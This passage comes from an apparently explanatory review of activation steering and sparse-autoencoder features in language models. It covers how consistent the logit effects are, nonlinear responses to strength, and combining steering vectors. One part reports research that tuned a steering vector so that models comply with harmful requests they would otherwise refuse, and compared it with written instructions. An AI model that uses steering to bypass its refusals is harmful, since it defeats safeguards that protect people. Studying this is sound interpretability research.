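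C = average of vⱼ · vₖ over all pairs = (‖v₁ + … + vₙ‖² − n) / (n(n − 1))

C equals 1 if the feature changes the logits in the same direction every time, and it is close to 0 if the directions are unrelated. Hoang and colleagues say that a feature has one consistent direction only if C is at least 0.80. At 0.80, the individual effects typically lie about 27 degrees from their common direction.

The film-review example from earlier would fail. Ablating "praise" changes a single logit, but the change has the opposite sign when the praise is negated. If one review in ten is negated, the ten directions add up to a vector of length 8, so C = (64 − 10)/90 = 0.6.

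A low C can have several causes, so Hoang and colleagues also looked for weaker kinds of structure, such as effects that all lie in a space of two to eight dimensions. They applied these tests to features for stored facts and features for operations on the prompt.

The fact features came from a method for finding the features responsible for the model's answer about which country a city is in. The method copies features from a sentence about Tokyo into one about Paris and keeps those needed to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answers about the city's language or continent.

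The operation features were active in at least 90 per cent of the examples of one of four tasks:

- In *copying*, a string of random words appears twice, and the model must repeat the word that followed it the first time.
- In *word labelling*, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of words, and the model must find which set occurs in a new list and give its label.
- In *rule completion*, the model must apply rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
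- In *translation*, the examples in the prompt determine the target language, but the answer also depends on vocabulary the model has already learned.

The third SAE design in the results below, called Matryoshka, learns nested dictionaries of increasing size.

| Features | SAE design | Number analysed | One consistent direction | Weaker low-dimensional order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Penalty on coefficients | 7,715 | 5 (0.06%) | 14% |
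| Facts | Fixed number of largest coefficients | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 36% |
| Facts | Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 30% |
| Operations | All three | 239 | 3 (1.3%) | 1.3% |

The total for operations counts a feature once for each task that selected it. A single consistent direction was about as rare for facts as for operations, but the two differ in the last column. Removing a feature for France might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another, which would produce effects in a handful of directions.

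These numbers have several limitations. Many features fit none of the categories, including 159 of the 239 for operations, so the finding that operation features have scattered effects rests mainly on the remaining 80. A feature with a mean cosine of 0.7 has fairly similar effects but misses the threshold, so it is counted the same as one with a cosine of zero. The search for fact features was also loose. In one design, it selected 12,900 features, a fifth of the dictionary, and many of these probably have little to do with countries.

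### Important features without a stable direction

Hoang and colleagues ruled out one explanation for the scattered effects, that the operation features do nothing important and ablating them produces little more than noise. They removed each task's whole set of these features at once, added the reconstruction error back, and measured the model's accuracy.

The clearest result came from word labelling, where removing one SAE's nine features for the task cut accuracy from 100 per cent to 18.4 per cent. Accuracy started at 100 per cent because the test used only examples that the model normally gets right. Removing nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6 per cent on average across twenty such control sets. None of the nine task features had effects in a single consistent direction. One had effects in a few dimensions, three had diffuse effects,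 and five fitted no category.

Removing the selected features hurt performance more than removing the controls in all twelve combinations of task and SAE design, though the loss ranged from 4 to 82 percentage points. The controls can't match the selected features perfectly, because the selection rule had already picked nearly all the features active in more than 90 per cent of examples. This mismatch is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points. The researchers removed the nine features together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them matter individually.

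A feature can therefore be essential to a task without pushing the logits in a fixed direction. Suppose a copying feature always adds 2 to the logit of the word to be copied and changes no other logit. If the word is "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next, the cosine between the two effects is zero. The feature still promotes the correct word both times, so someone could rely on it to strengthen copying.

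A low mean cosine can thus mean either that a feature is erratic or that it serves the same function on every prompt but changes the output differently each time. Telling these apart would require measuring the effect relative to the task, for instance as the change in the correct answer's logit. The accuracy test measures something similar for whole sets of features, and its results suggest that at least some of the scatter arises because the correct answer changes from prompt to prompt.

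### Predicting side effects before an edit

Repeating an edit in dozens of contexts for every feature in a large dictionary takes a lot of compute, so Duan asked whether statistics that need little compute could identify well-behaved features in advance. The study used 300 features from each of four models, GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

To find out how each feature really behaved, Duan added its component at a strength of 1 to the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Some of the passages activated the feature strongly and others didn't activate it at all. Duan then calculated two quantities:

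- *Stability* is the average cosine between the change in the logits in one context and the mean change over all contexts. The main version ignores the sign of the cosine, so it doesn't penalise effects that reverse.
- *Collateral* is the number of SAE features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits.

The predictors could be computed without making any edits. They included how close the feature is to others in the dictionary, how often it is active, which other features are active with it, and how strongly it would affect the logits if it went straight to the final matrix. A regression on these predictors ranked unseen features moderately well, with a correlation between predicted and actual rank of 0.40 to 0.59 for a version of stability that counts reversals, and 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of later features disturbed.

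In GPT-2-small, the best predictor was crowding in the dictionary. In Pythia-70M, crowding and the other geometric statistics together barely predicted the number of disturbed features (a correlation of 0.09). The component's direct effect on the logits best predicted this number in both Pythia-70M and Llama. In Gemma, the best single predictor was the length of the encoder vector, but it predicted only the version of stability that counts reversals. None of the predictors predicted Gemma's main stability measure.

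A researcher with a new model can therefore reuse Duan's procedure but not its results. The regression can predict a feature's side effects before anyone edits that feature, but it must first be fitted to the measured side effects of editing many other features in the same dictionary.

Duan also tested whether the predictions help in choosing features. In each model, the regression picked 25 to 32 features that it expected to be clean and as many that it expected to be messy, and Duan steered with both groups on new passages:

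| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71* |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.21* | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.21* | 0.21 | 0.28 |

An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant. The features expected to be clean were better on both measures only in GPT-2-small. In Pythia they were more stable, and in the two larger models they only had less collateral. With a dictionary four times larger for the same Llama model, they were more stable but no longer had less collateral.

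Stability differed much more between models than between clean and messy features. In Gemma and Llama, even the features chosen as clean had a stability of about 0.2. If their effects were similar in size across contexts, the mean cosine between the effects in two contexts was at most about 0.05, far below the 0.80 that Hoang and colleagues require. Screening can find features with fewer side effects, but in these two models it didn't find features whose effects had a consistent direction across contexts.

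Duan's edits were also very small. In Llama, a typical edit changed the logits by a vector of length 12.8, which is less than 0.04 per logit if spread evenly over the vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Stronger edits may behave differently. In GPT-2-small, doubling the strength preserved the stability advantage but weakened the collateral advantage.

### Layer, strength and context in generated text

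In January 2026, Ronge and colleagues reported an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's results with Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs for all 32 of its layers, looking at the generated texts themselves. They reproduced the basic results. A feature for coffee in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Turning the feature up made the model name coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita. A sentence about a crop grown in Brazil for Swedish breakfasts no longer mentioned coffee when the feature was turned down.

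Other features did not behave as their labels suggested. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". Turning it down made the model write about a casket at a funeral instead of a coffin. Steering with a feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also suppressed the word "exposure" in advice on photography. A feature for pigeons and "airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and stronger steering never produced a pigeon.

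Edits to middle layers gave the best control, while edits to early layers tended to make the text chaotic and edits to late layers tended to have little effect. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues, who found the best output features in late layers. The difference may come from the models or from how the two studies set the strength of the edits. Arad and colleagues scaled each edit to the largest coefficient in the representation, whereas Ronge and colleagues chose coefficients by hand. The residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, so a given coefficient is relatively weaker in a late layer. Ronge and colleagues used a coefficient of −20 for the "coff" feature in layer 29, compared with 2 or −2 for the coffee feature in layer 18.

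Small changes in strength could also change the topic in odd ways. Steering with a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at 2. A feature for coffee's health effects produced coffee at a coefficient of 5 but hot tea at 6.

Context affected when features were active, often in ways their labels didn't mention. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on "coffee" alone but active on words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison". Clamping or ablating this feature would therefore change the representation by different amounts in "coffee" and "cup of coffee".

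Ronge and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate problems and acknowledge that the examples aren't representative. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern for safety-critical uses. But some of the failures may be accidents of sampling. The model sampled its words at random, with the same seed throughout, so a slight change in the probabilities can change one word and everything after it. One text at each strength isn't enough to tell whether the tennis feature favours soccer at low strengths. The "coff" feature is stronger evidence of a wrong label, because its activations are consistent with its effect on the text.

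### From the next token to a whole text

Hoang and colleagues and Duan measure changes in the logits for one token, and neither study scores longer texts. An edit can have a consistent effect on what the model writes even when its effects on the logits have low consistency, partly because a cosine gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight. Suppose an edit raises the logit of "Paris" by 3 in two contexts and randomly moves each of 256,000 other logits up or down by 0.02. The odds of "Paris" against a typical other word rise about twentyfold in both contexts, but the cosine between the two effects is only about 0.08 because the many tiny changes together outweigh the large one.

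An edit can also promote different words in different prompts that serve the same purpose. Ronge and colleagues found that a feature for regret and sadness turned a sentence about summer and another about the best event in someone's life into unhappy stories. The words that make a sentence sad depend on its subject and grammar, so such a feature might reliably control a text's mood despite a low mean cosine.

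Small effects on single tokens can also add up. Suppose an edit raises the chance that the next word mentions a topic from 1 to 3 per cent, which is hard to notice in one word. If the chance stayed the same at every position, the probability of at least one mention in 100 words would rise from 63 to 95 per cent. In practice the chance changes, because each word the model writes becomes part of the context for the next. A first mention of coffee makes a second more likely even without steering, and a single ungrammatical word can disrupt the rest of the sentence.

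Arad and colleagues provide some evidence that next-token effects carry over to whole texts. Features that promoted their listed words after one neutral prompt also did so more often in texts of up to 20 tokens. But this result concerns particular words, not opinions or style. A strong, predictable effect on the logits also does not guarantee readable text. The "hair" feature had one of the clearest effects on the next token, but at a high strength it made the model write "hair" repeatedly until the text ended.

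## Changing the strength and combining components

If the rest of the network responded linearly to components, doubling the steering strength would double the effect, and adding two components would give the sum of their separate effects. Most of the edits described so far change one component at a time, often at a single strength, so they provide little evidence for or against either prediction.

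### Log-odds and strength

As steering gets stronger, the probability of the intended behaviour often rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. This looks like a failure of proportionality, but a perfectly linear effect on the log-odds produces the same curve. Suppose the log-odds of a behaviour start at −4 and each unit of strength adds 2:

| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
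| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Bigelow and colleagues build a theory of steering on this relation. They treat the log-odds as the model's belief that it should behave in a certain way, for example like a narcissist. Steering shifts this belief by a fixed amount, and examples of the behaviour in the prompt add evidence for it:

log-odds = b + a m + γN^(1−α)

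Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the starting belief. The researchers fit a, b, γ and α to the data. The exponent makes each additional example count less than the previous one.

The term a m rests on the assumption that a linear probe with weights along the steering vector d can read the belief. If it can, adding m d raises the probe's output by m‖d‖² in every text. The theory also assumes that the network responds linearly to the quantity the probe measures, and the experiments test this on the network's answers.

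In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement, with up to 128 examples of a persona's answers in the prompt. Across five personas, the formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The formula also predicted the number of examples needed for the persona to become the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. In the table's example, with γ = 1 and α = ½, the unsteered model needs 16 examples, compared with four at a strength of 1 and 36 at a strength of −1.

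This is good evidence of an orderly response, but the correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds, because many other smooth rising curves would correlate almost as well when the probabilities run from near zero to near one. The formula also describes averages over many questions, and Bigelow and colleagues note that it fits the averages better than the raw data. An average can rise smoothly even if steering has the wrong effect on some questions, as it did in the film-review example.

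The pattern stayed orderly only at strengths from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in one model, phi-4-mini.

### Direction and length

A single number for strength hides the fact that adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of a representation. Take a representation of length 10 and add a perpendicular vector to it:

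| Length of added vector | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle turned | 0° | 45° | 63° | 72° |
| New length | 10 | 14.1 | 22.4 | 31.6 |

Most layers rescale the residual stream before processing it, so they respond mainly to its direction. The first ten units of steering strength turn the representation by 45 degrees, but the third ten turn it by only 8. The effect of steering can therefore level off at high strengths even if the model responds in exact proportion to the angle.

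A representation's direction seems to carry most of its information about concepts. Linear probes for sentiment, for example, work about as well when every representation is rescaled to the same length, but fail when given only the length. Under strong steering, however, forcing the edited representation back to its original length makes the text worse than letting it grow. Setting the angle and length separately may therefore work better than using one strength for both.

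### A second effect at higher strength

Changing the strength can also change the kind of effect that steering has. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied an SAE feature in Qwen3-1.7B labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it responds most to phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model eight questions about its own nature and sampled twelve answers to each at five strengths. For comparison, they steered with a feature for humans creating art and counted how often philosophical vocabulary appeared.

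| Feature and measure | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI self-disclaimer: answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Humans creating art: answers with philosophical words | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

These strengths are large but not unreasonable for this model, whose representations have an average length of about 1,577 in the prompt and 840 in the generated text. A perpendicular edit of length 500 would rotate the representation of a typical prompt token by about 18 degrees and that of a typical generated token by about 31 degrees.

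The art feature behaves almost as its label suggests, but turning up the disclaimer feature makes disclaimers rarer. At a strength of 500, the model often takes on the voice of a philosopher and describes itself as deep in contemplation. Words typical of introspection rise from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words.

A falling curve can also mean that the text has broken down. Philosophical words almost disappeared when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen set a third feature, for metaphysical questions, to 1,000. But 88.9 per cent of those answers were repeated words or nonsense, so the fall is not evidence of what the feature means.

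Automatic checks can easily miss milder damage. A common type flags a text if it is very short, repeats one word many times in a row or contains a long run of the same character. This check flagged none of the philosophical answers at a strength of 500, but most of them were repetitive. Their word variety, the number of different words divided by the total, was only 46 per cent of its unsteered level. Only 12 of the 96 answers had normal variety and no repeated sequence of five words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

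Another common check measures how probable the unsteered model finds the text. This check can score repetitive text above text with a real change of style, because repeated phrases are easier to predict. Studies that relied on either check may therefore have overestimated the range of strengths at which steering does not degrade the text.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a cleaner case in Gemma-2-2B, where a similar feature has the label "disclaimer and comparison with humans". At a strength of −200, every answer used a "we" voice, up from 5.6 per cent without steering, and word variety stayed at 98 per cent of its normal level. They describe this voice as replacing the disclaimer, but 61.1 per cent of the answers still contained one, down from 97.2 per cent. One would expect fewer disclaimers after turning down a disclaimer feature, but the shift to "we" is surprising because nothing in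 the label refers to it.

The sign of the edit also matters. A sparse autoencoder never assigns a negative coefficient, so subtracting 200 from the coefficient of an inactive or weakly active feature produces a representation that the decomposition doesn't describe. The feature's label was never meant to cover such cases, so they can't show that it is wrong, but people who steer with negative strengths often rely on it there.

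It is unclear how common such changes are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features of the Qwen model, using 12,000 generated texts and a rule they had fixed in advance. The rule flagged one feature, which they rejected after reading the texts. But the rule missed the disclaimer feature, and Qwen's text became repetitive at the strengths that changed its style. The screen therefore can't show whether such changes are common or rare.

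### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt built a single vector that steers a language model for a different task at each of four strengths, and for only that task. This is a counterexample to Olah's rule that a longer vector means a more intense feature.

Hewitt found the vector by gradient descent instead of taking it from an autoencoder or from contrasting texts. Training raises the likelihood of example responses, with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty discourages unnecessary changes to the model's predictions. One of the four tasks is to respond with negative sentiment to requests for text such as a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Another language model judges the sentiment. Hewitt chose negative sentiment because ordinary responses already tend to be slightly positive.

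A few ordinary units are enough to produce this kind of behaviour. Let x be the amount of the vector in the representation, and let a later layer compute

p = max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

The sum p is zero up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, returns to zero at x = 3 and stays there. A second sum, q, has every threshold higher by 2, so it peaks at x = 4. If p promotes gloomy words and q promotes French ones, then raising the strength from 2 to 4 changes the text from gloomy to French instead of making it gloomier.

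A real network contains many thousands of such units, and a steering vector has thousands of coordinates to adjust. Training only has to find one line through the space that passes through four suitable regions, so the existence of such a line is less surprising than it first seems. It still shows that not every direction has the same meaning at all strengths.

### The interaction between two edits

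For two components, let f be the logit of some word. The interaction is the part of their joint effect that the separate effects don't explain:

I = f(h + d₁ + d₂) − f(h + d₁) − f(h + d₂) + f(h)

If f is linear, the interaction I is zero. For small edits, I is approximately d₁ᵀH d₂, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. H depends on the part of the network after the edit, so I can be nonzero even when d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal. In the film-review example, the components were orthogonal, but the interaction was 1, larger than either separate effect.

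Hewitt again provides an extreme case: two trained vectors that each steer for their own task but whose sum steers for an unrelated third. Three units can reproduce the pattern. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts of the two vectors, and let the units compute

max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁) and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Adding only the first vector, at a strength of 1, activates only the first unit, and adding only the second vector activates only the second. Adding both switches these two units off and activates the third.

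### Three features suppressed together

SAE features can also interact, although they were not trained to. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three features of the Qwen model: the disclaimer feature, one for the philosophy of mind and one for wonder at the cosmos. The cosines between them were −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. When they subtracted any one feature with a coefficient of 500, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they subtracted all three, some texts kept their layout but lost their content, such as a tomato soup recipe that listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

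The joint edit is also larger. The three unit vectors add up to a vector of length 1.91, so subtracting each at strength 500 moves the representation by 955. To separate the effect of size from that of direction, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested 50 random vectors of length 1,000. Subtracting these changed the length and angle of the representations by about as much as the joint edit did. Placeholder codes appeared in 7 of 72 texts after the joint edit and in 6 of 2,400 after the random ones. On the recipe prompt alone, the counts were 4 of 12 and 2 of 400. Subtracting only the philosophy feature, at strength 1,000, produced codes in 1 of 90 texts.

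They then tried five other sets of three features, matched for size and near-orthogonality, and found no placeholder codes in 360 texts. This suggests that the codes depend on which features are edited. It doesn't show that the original three are unusually important, because texts from the other sets failed the check for loops and very short answers more often (8.3 to 54.2 per cent, depending on the set, against 4.2 per cent for the original three).

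Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the model can lose any one of these features but needs at least some of them to fill a text with content. But they chose these features for being more active in introspective answers than in texts such as recipes, so a recipe should contain little of them to remove. Subtracting 500 units of each may mainly push the representation in an unfamiliar direction. If so, the experiment shows that edits that are harmless alone can be harmful together, which is important for steering, but it doesn't show that the model was relying on the three features.

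A test on Llama-3.1-8B shows how much the comparison depends on size. The texts are again recipes and other practical instructions, and word variety is relative to unsteered text:

| Edit | Texts | Failed the check | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, −10 each | 24 | 20.8% | 0.30 |
| One feature, −10 | 30 | 0% | 0.80 |
| One feature, −17.9 | 24 | 12.5% | 0.27 |
| Random directions, −17.9 | 120 | 0% | 0.90 |

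At equal size, editing one feature does roughly as much damage as editing three jointly. The joint edit had five failures against three for the single edit, with about the same word variety, although it looks far worse when the two are compared at equal strengths. In the opposite direction, however, the joint edit reduced word variety to 0.42, while a single-feature edit of the same size reduced it only to 0.79. In both Llama comparisons, as in Qwen, feature directions do more damage than random ones.

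### Adding ordinary steering vectors

People who combine edits in practice usually want two behaviours at once, such as a formal tone and short sentences. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tests pairs of vectors for writing style, built from contrasting texts, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A language model scored each text from 0 to 100 for how clearly it showed each trait and for coherence. Four ways of combining the vectors, one of them at two layers, all weakened the traits:

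| Method | Loss of trait score, Qwen | Coherence, Qwen | Loss of trait score, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average unit vectors, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average unit vectors, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

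Some of this loss should occur even in a perfectly linear model, so it isn't evidence against additivity. Averaging two tuned vectors at the same layer gives each of them half the strength that worked best alone. The averages of unit vectors are also fairly weak edits, which probably explains their high coherence. Each vector's share falls further as more traits are added, and with four traits, most methods showed no sign of the intended styles on summaries and emails.

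The first two methods are a fairer test because they apply the vectors at or near full strength. They still lost 16 to 29 points, and coherence fell well below the 75 that the researchers required when tuning each vector alone. Two edits that are each just within the safe range can easily exceed it when combined. Lowering both strengths restores coherence but weakens the traits, so there may be no setting that keeps both at their original level.

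Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about simple addition in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They note that van der Weij and others mostly failed when they added a sum of several vectors, while Stolfo and others successfully combined two instructions by adding their vectors at different layers. Kang and colleagues suspected that poorly chosen layers and strengths caused the failures. They tuned vectors for three purposes (answering in another language, complying with harmful requests and being concise) in four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The language vector worked best in an early layer and the other two in a middle layer.

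Kang and colleagues scored each combination by the harmonic mean of its separate scores, including one for relevance. This mean is low if any one score is low, so a combination can't do well by achieving one goal at the expense of another. Language and compliance combined well, and in all four models they beat, on average, written instructions asking for both. Language and conciseness were less dependable, with results that varied more between languages and were generally worse than those of written instructions. One German answer listed as a success is short but has two grammatical errors in its ten words.

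Combining all three vectors also worked better than written instructions in every model. But the models often refused when instructed in writing to comply with something harmful, so the instructions were a weak baseline. Measuring additivity would instead require comparing each vector's effect in the combination with its effect alone.

Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly orthogonal. The vectors for language and compliance had a cosine close to zero. Those for language and conciseness overlapped slightly in late layers, but the researchers added these vectors in early and middle layers, where the overlap was smaller. Unrelated directions are usually almost orthogonal anyway, and orthogonal vectors can still interact in later layers. Three pairs of vectors are too few to show whether near-orthogonality makes vectors combine well.

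Separate tuning can't be the whole explanation either, because the writing-style study also tuned each vector's layer and strength, and adding the vectors at different layers still lowered scores by 19 to 27 points. Perhaps two styles interfere with each other more than a language and a willingness to comply do, because both styles change the same words. In that case, the result for one pair of behaviours would not reliably predict the result for another.

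### Conceptors

If a concept needs several directions, adding one vector for it leaves out most of its structure. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, replace the vector with a matrix called a conceptor. They record representations of texts from both ends of a scale, such as positive and negative reviews, and compute the average R of xxᵀ over these representations x. The conceptor is

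C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where α sets how selective it is. Along each principal direction of R, with strength σ, multiplying by C keeps a fraction σ/(σ + α⁻²) of the representation. With α = 1, a direction with σ = 9 keeps 90 per cent, and one with σ = 0.1 keeps about 9 per cent.

Conceptors combine by rules modelled on logic. NOT C is I − C, which keeps what C removes. A AND B is (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹, which keeps mainly the directions that both conceptors keep. If A and B each keep 90 per cent of a direction, A AND B keeps 82 per cent. If one keeps 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, A AND B keeps about 10 per cent.

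AND therefore finds what two concepts share and doesn't produce both effects at once. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured an overlap of only 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the spaces for sentiment and political leaning, so there is little shared content for AND to find. For attitudes to abortion and to LGBTQ rights, the overlap was about 0.50, and AND was more informative. OR, which keeps the directions of either concept, is the natural counterpart of adding two vectors, but their experiments concentrate on AND and on removing one concept from another.

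In tests on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, 13 per cent of the texts steered with conceptors were degenerate, against 58 per cent for methods that add a vector. Conceptors steered at least as well as those methods in layers where a concept spanned several dimensions. Multiplying by a conceptor may be gentler than adding a vector because it mostly rescales what is already in the representation. However, the matrix alone does not show which end of the scale is positive, because xxᵀ is the same for x and −x and the two ends are pooled.

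### Whether trained vectors are unnatural

One objection to Hewitt's experiments is that the vectors are artificial, because gradient descent searched thousands of dimensions to find a vector with a strange property. The linear representation hypothesis concerns the features a model uses, and nobody has shown that these vectors are features.

Hewitt replies that the usual alternatives are no more natural, because the average of many representations is an odd object in a high-dimensional space and it isn't clear what should count as a basic feature. Hewitt adds that trained vectors steer better and damage the text less. Anyone who relies on the distinction should define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that this may be possible.

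Better steering is weak evidence that a direction is natural, because a vector can steer well by exploiting a quirk of the network. One could call a direction natural if the representations of ordinary texts vary along it as the concept varies, over the same range as the edit. Researchers could check this with recorded representations, and it would probably exclude many trained vectors. But it would also exclude SAE features at negative strengths or at ten times their maximum, which several of the best-known steering demonstrations use.

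The usual methods also differ in which directions they identify as natural. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared vectors from four steering methods with SAE features for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The feature for a concept ranked among the top 20 in the decomposition of that concept's vector in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, no more often than chance could explain. If difference vectors and SAE features were both the model's own concepts, they should match far more often.

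The objection is stronger as a point about frequency. One counterexample refutes the claim that every direction has a single effect that grows with its strength, but it doesn't show how many directions are exceptions. If only one direction in a billion made the model do different tasks at different strengths, gradient descent might still find it, but a researcher choosing among SAE features would probably never come across it. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear and argues only that safety work should not depend on their being so.

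For typical components, the experiments on SAE features and ordinary steering vectors are more informative, because nobody trained those to have strange effects. They show milder failures: a change of voice, repetitive text, and traits that weaken each other. They also show orderly responses over limited ranges, such as the −5 to 5 that Anthropic found for Claude 3 Sonnet. A vector trained for one task at one strength falls between these components and Hewitt's, because its training neither rewards strange effects at other strengths, as Hewitt's did, nor penalises them.

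## Steering vectors built from examples and what they decompose into

Most of the experiments so far began with a component and looked for its effect. Researchers who build a steering vector from contrasting examples instead choose the behaviour first, and can examine afterwards what the vector consists of. If models simply added one vector per concept, the difference between the representations of texts with and without a behaviour would be mostly that behaviour's component. The steering vector would then work on nearly every input, and a good dictionary would identify it.

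### Effects on single inputs

Early studies of these vectors mainly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on each input separately. They built vectors from 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality and attitudes, and steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer at seven steering strengths, and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope steerability. A slope of 2 means that each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 7.4, and a negative slope means that steering makes that answer less likely.

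Every dataset contained some inputs with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the inputs had them. Sometimes the slopes formed two separate clusters, which an average does not show.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the intended answer was A or B, so that the vector couldn't just encode a letter. Even so, some behaviours were easier to steer when the intended answer was A, and others when it was B. Correcting for a model's usual preference for one letter wouldn't remove this difference, because the letter also affects how much steering changes the answer. The letter plays the same role as negation in the film-review example. Such biases explained a large part of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

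The same behaviours tended to be steerable in both models (a rank correlation of 0.77), even though the models differ in size and training data. Vectors also transferred fairly well to prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Average steerability fell when the prompt changed, but steerability before and after the change was correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, which is a drawback because people often steer to get behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

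*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering at a strength of 1 moved the logits the wrong way on about a third of inputs overall, and on 3 to 50 per cent of inputs for individual behaviours. These figures count every shift in the wrong direction, however small, so they don't measure the share of answers that steering made worse.

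### Agreement and separation

Braun and colleagues then looked for properties of the examples that predict success. One is agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the differences for individual pairs of examples. Another is separation along the vector. After projecting all the representations onto the line through the two group means, they calculate

d′ = distance between the means / typical standard deviation within a group

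If the means are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1, and a boundary halfway between the means would misclassify about 31 per cent of normally distributed examples. Steering had larger effects on behaviours with high agreement and separation, and it moved fewer inputs the wrong way.

The link with effect size is partly a matter of length. Let δᵢ be the difference for one pair and θᵢ its angle to the steering vector v. Since v is the average of the δᵢ,

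‖v‖ = average of ‖δᵢ‖ cos θᵢ

If every difference has length 10, an average cosine of 0.9 with their mean gives a vector of length 9, and an average cosine of 0.3 gives one of length 3. At the same steering strength, the first edit is three times as large. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a related result for vectors built from correct and wrong answers. Examples with larger gaps gave stronger vectors, but much of the advantage disappeared when the vectors had the same length. Length doesn't explain why agreement also predicts fewer effects in the wrong direction, because making a vector longer changes the size of a small effect but not its sign.

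Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple an edit for behaviours the model represents nonlinearly. Poorly estimated vectors are a less likely cause of unreliable steering, at least with enough data, because Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from different random samples of 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other.

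The format of the examples affects a steering vector's direction much more than which examples are sampled. Seven kinds of prompt for the same behaviours gave vectors with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, though all seven steered about equally well on average. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports a similar result for function vectors, which capture a task that the model infers from examples in its prompt. Vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. A vector may therefore encode much about the format of its examples.

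Failing to steer a behaviour with a vector built in one way is also weak evidence that the behaviour has no usable direction. According to *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), hundreds of concepts that seem impossible to steer become steerable after small changes to the tokens and layers researchers take the vector from.

### How far the predictors generalise

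Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such predictors on six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of positive examples + total variance of negative examples)

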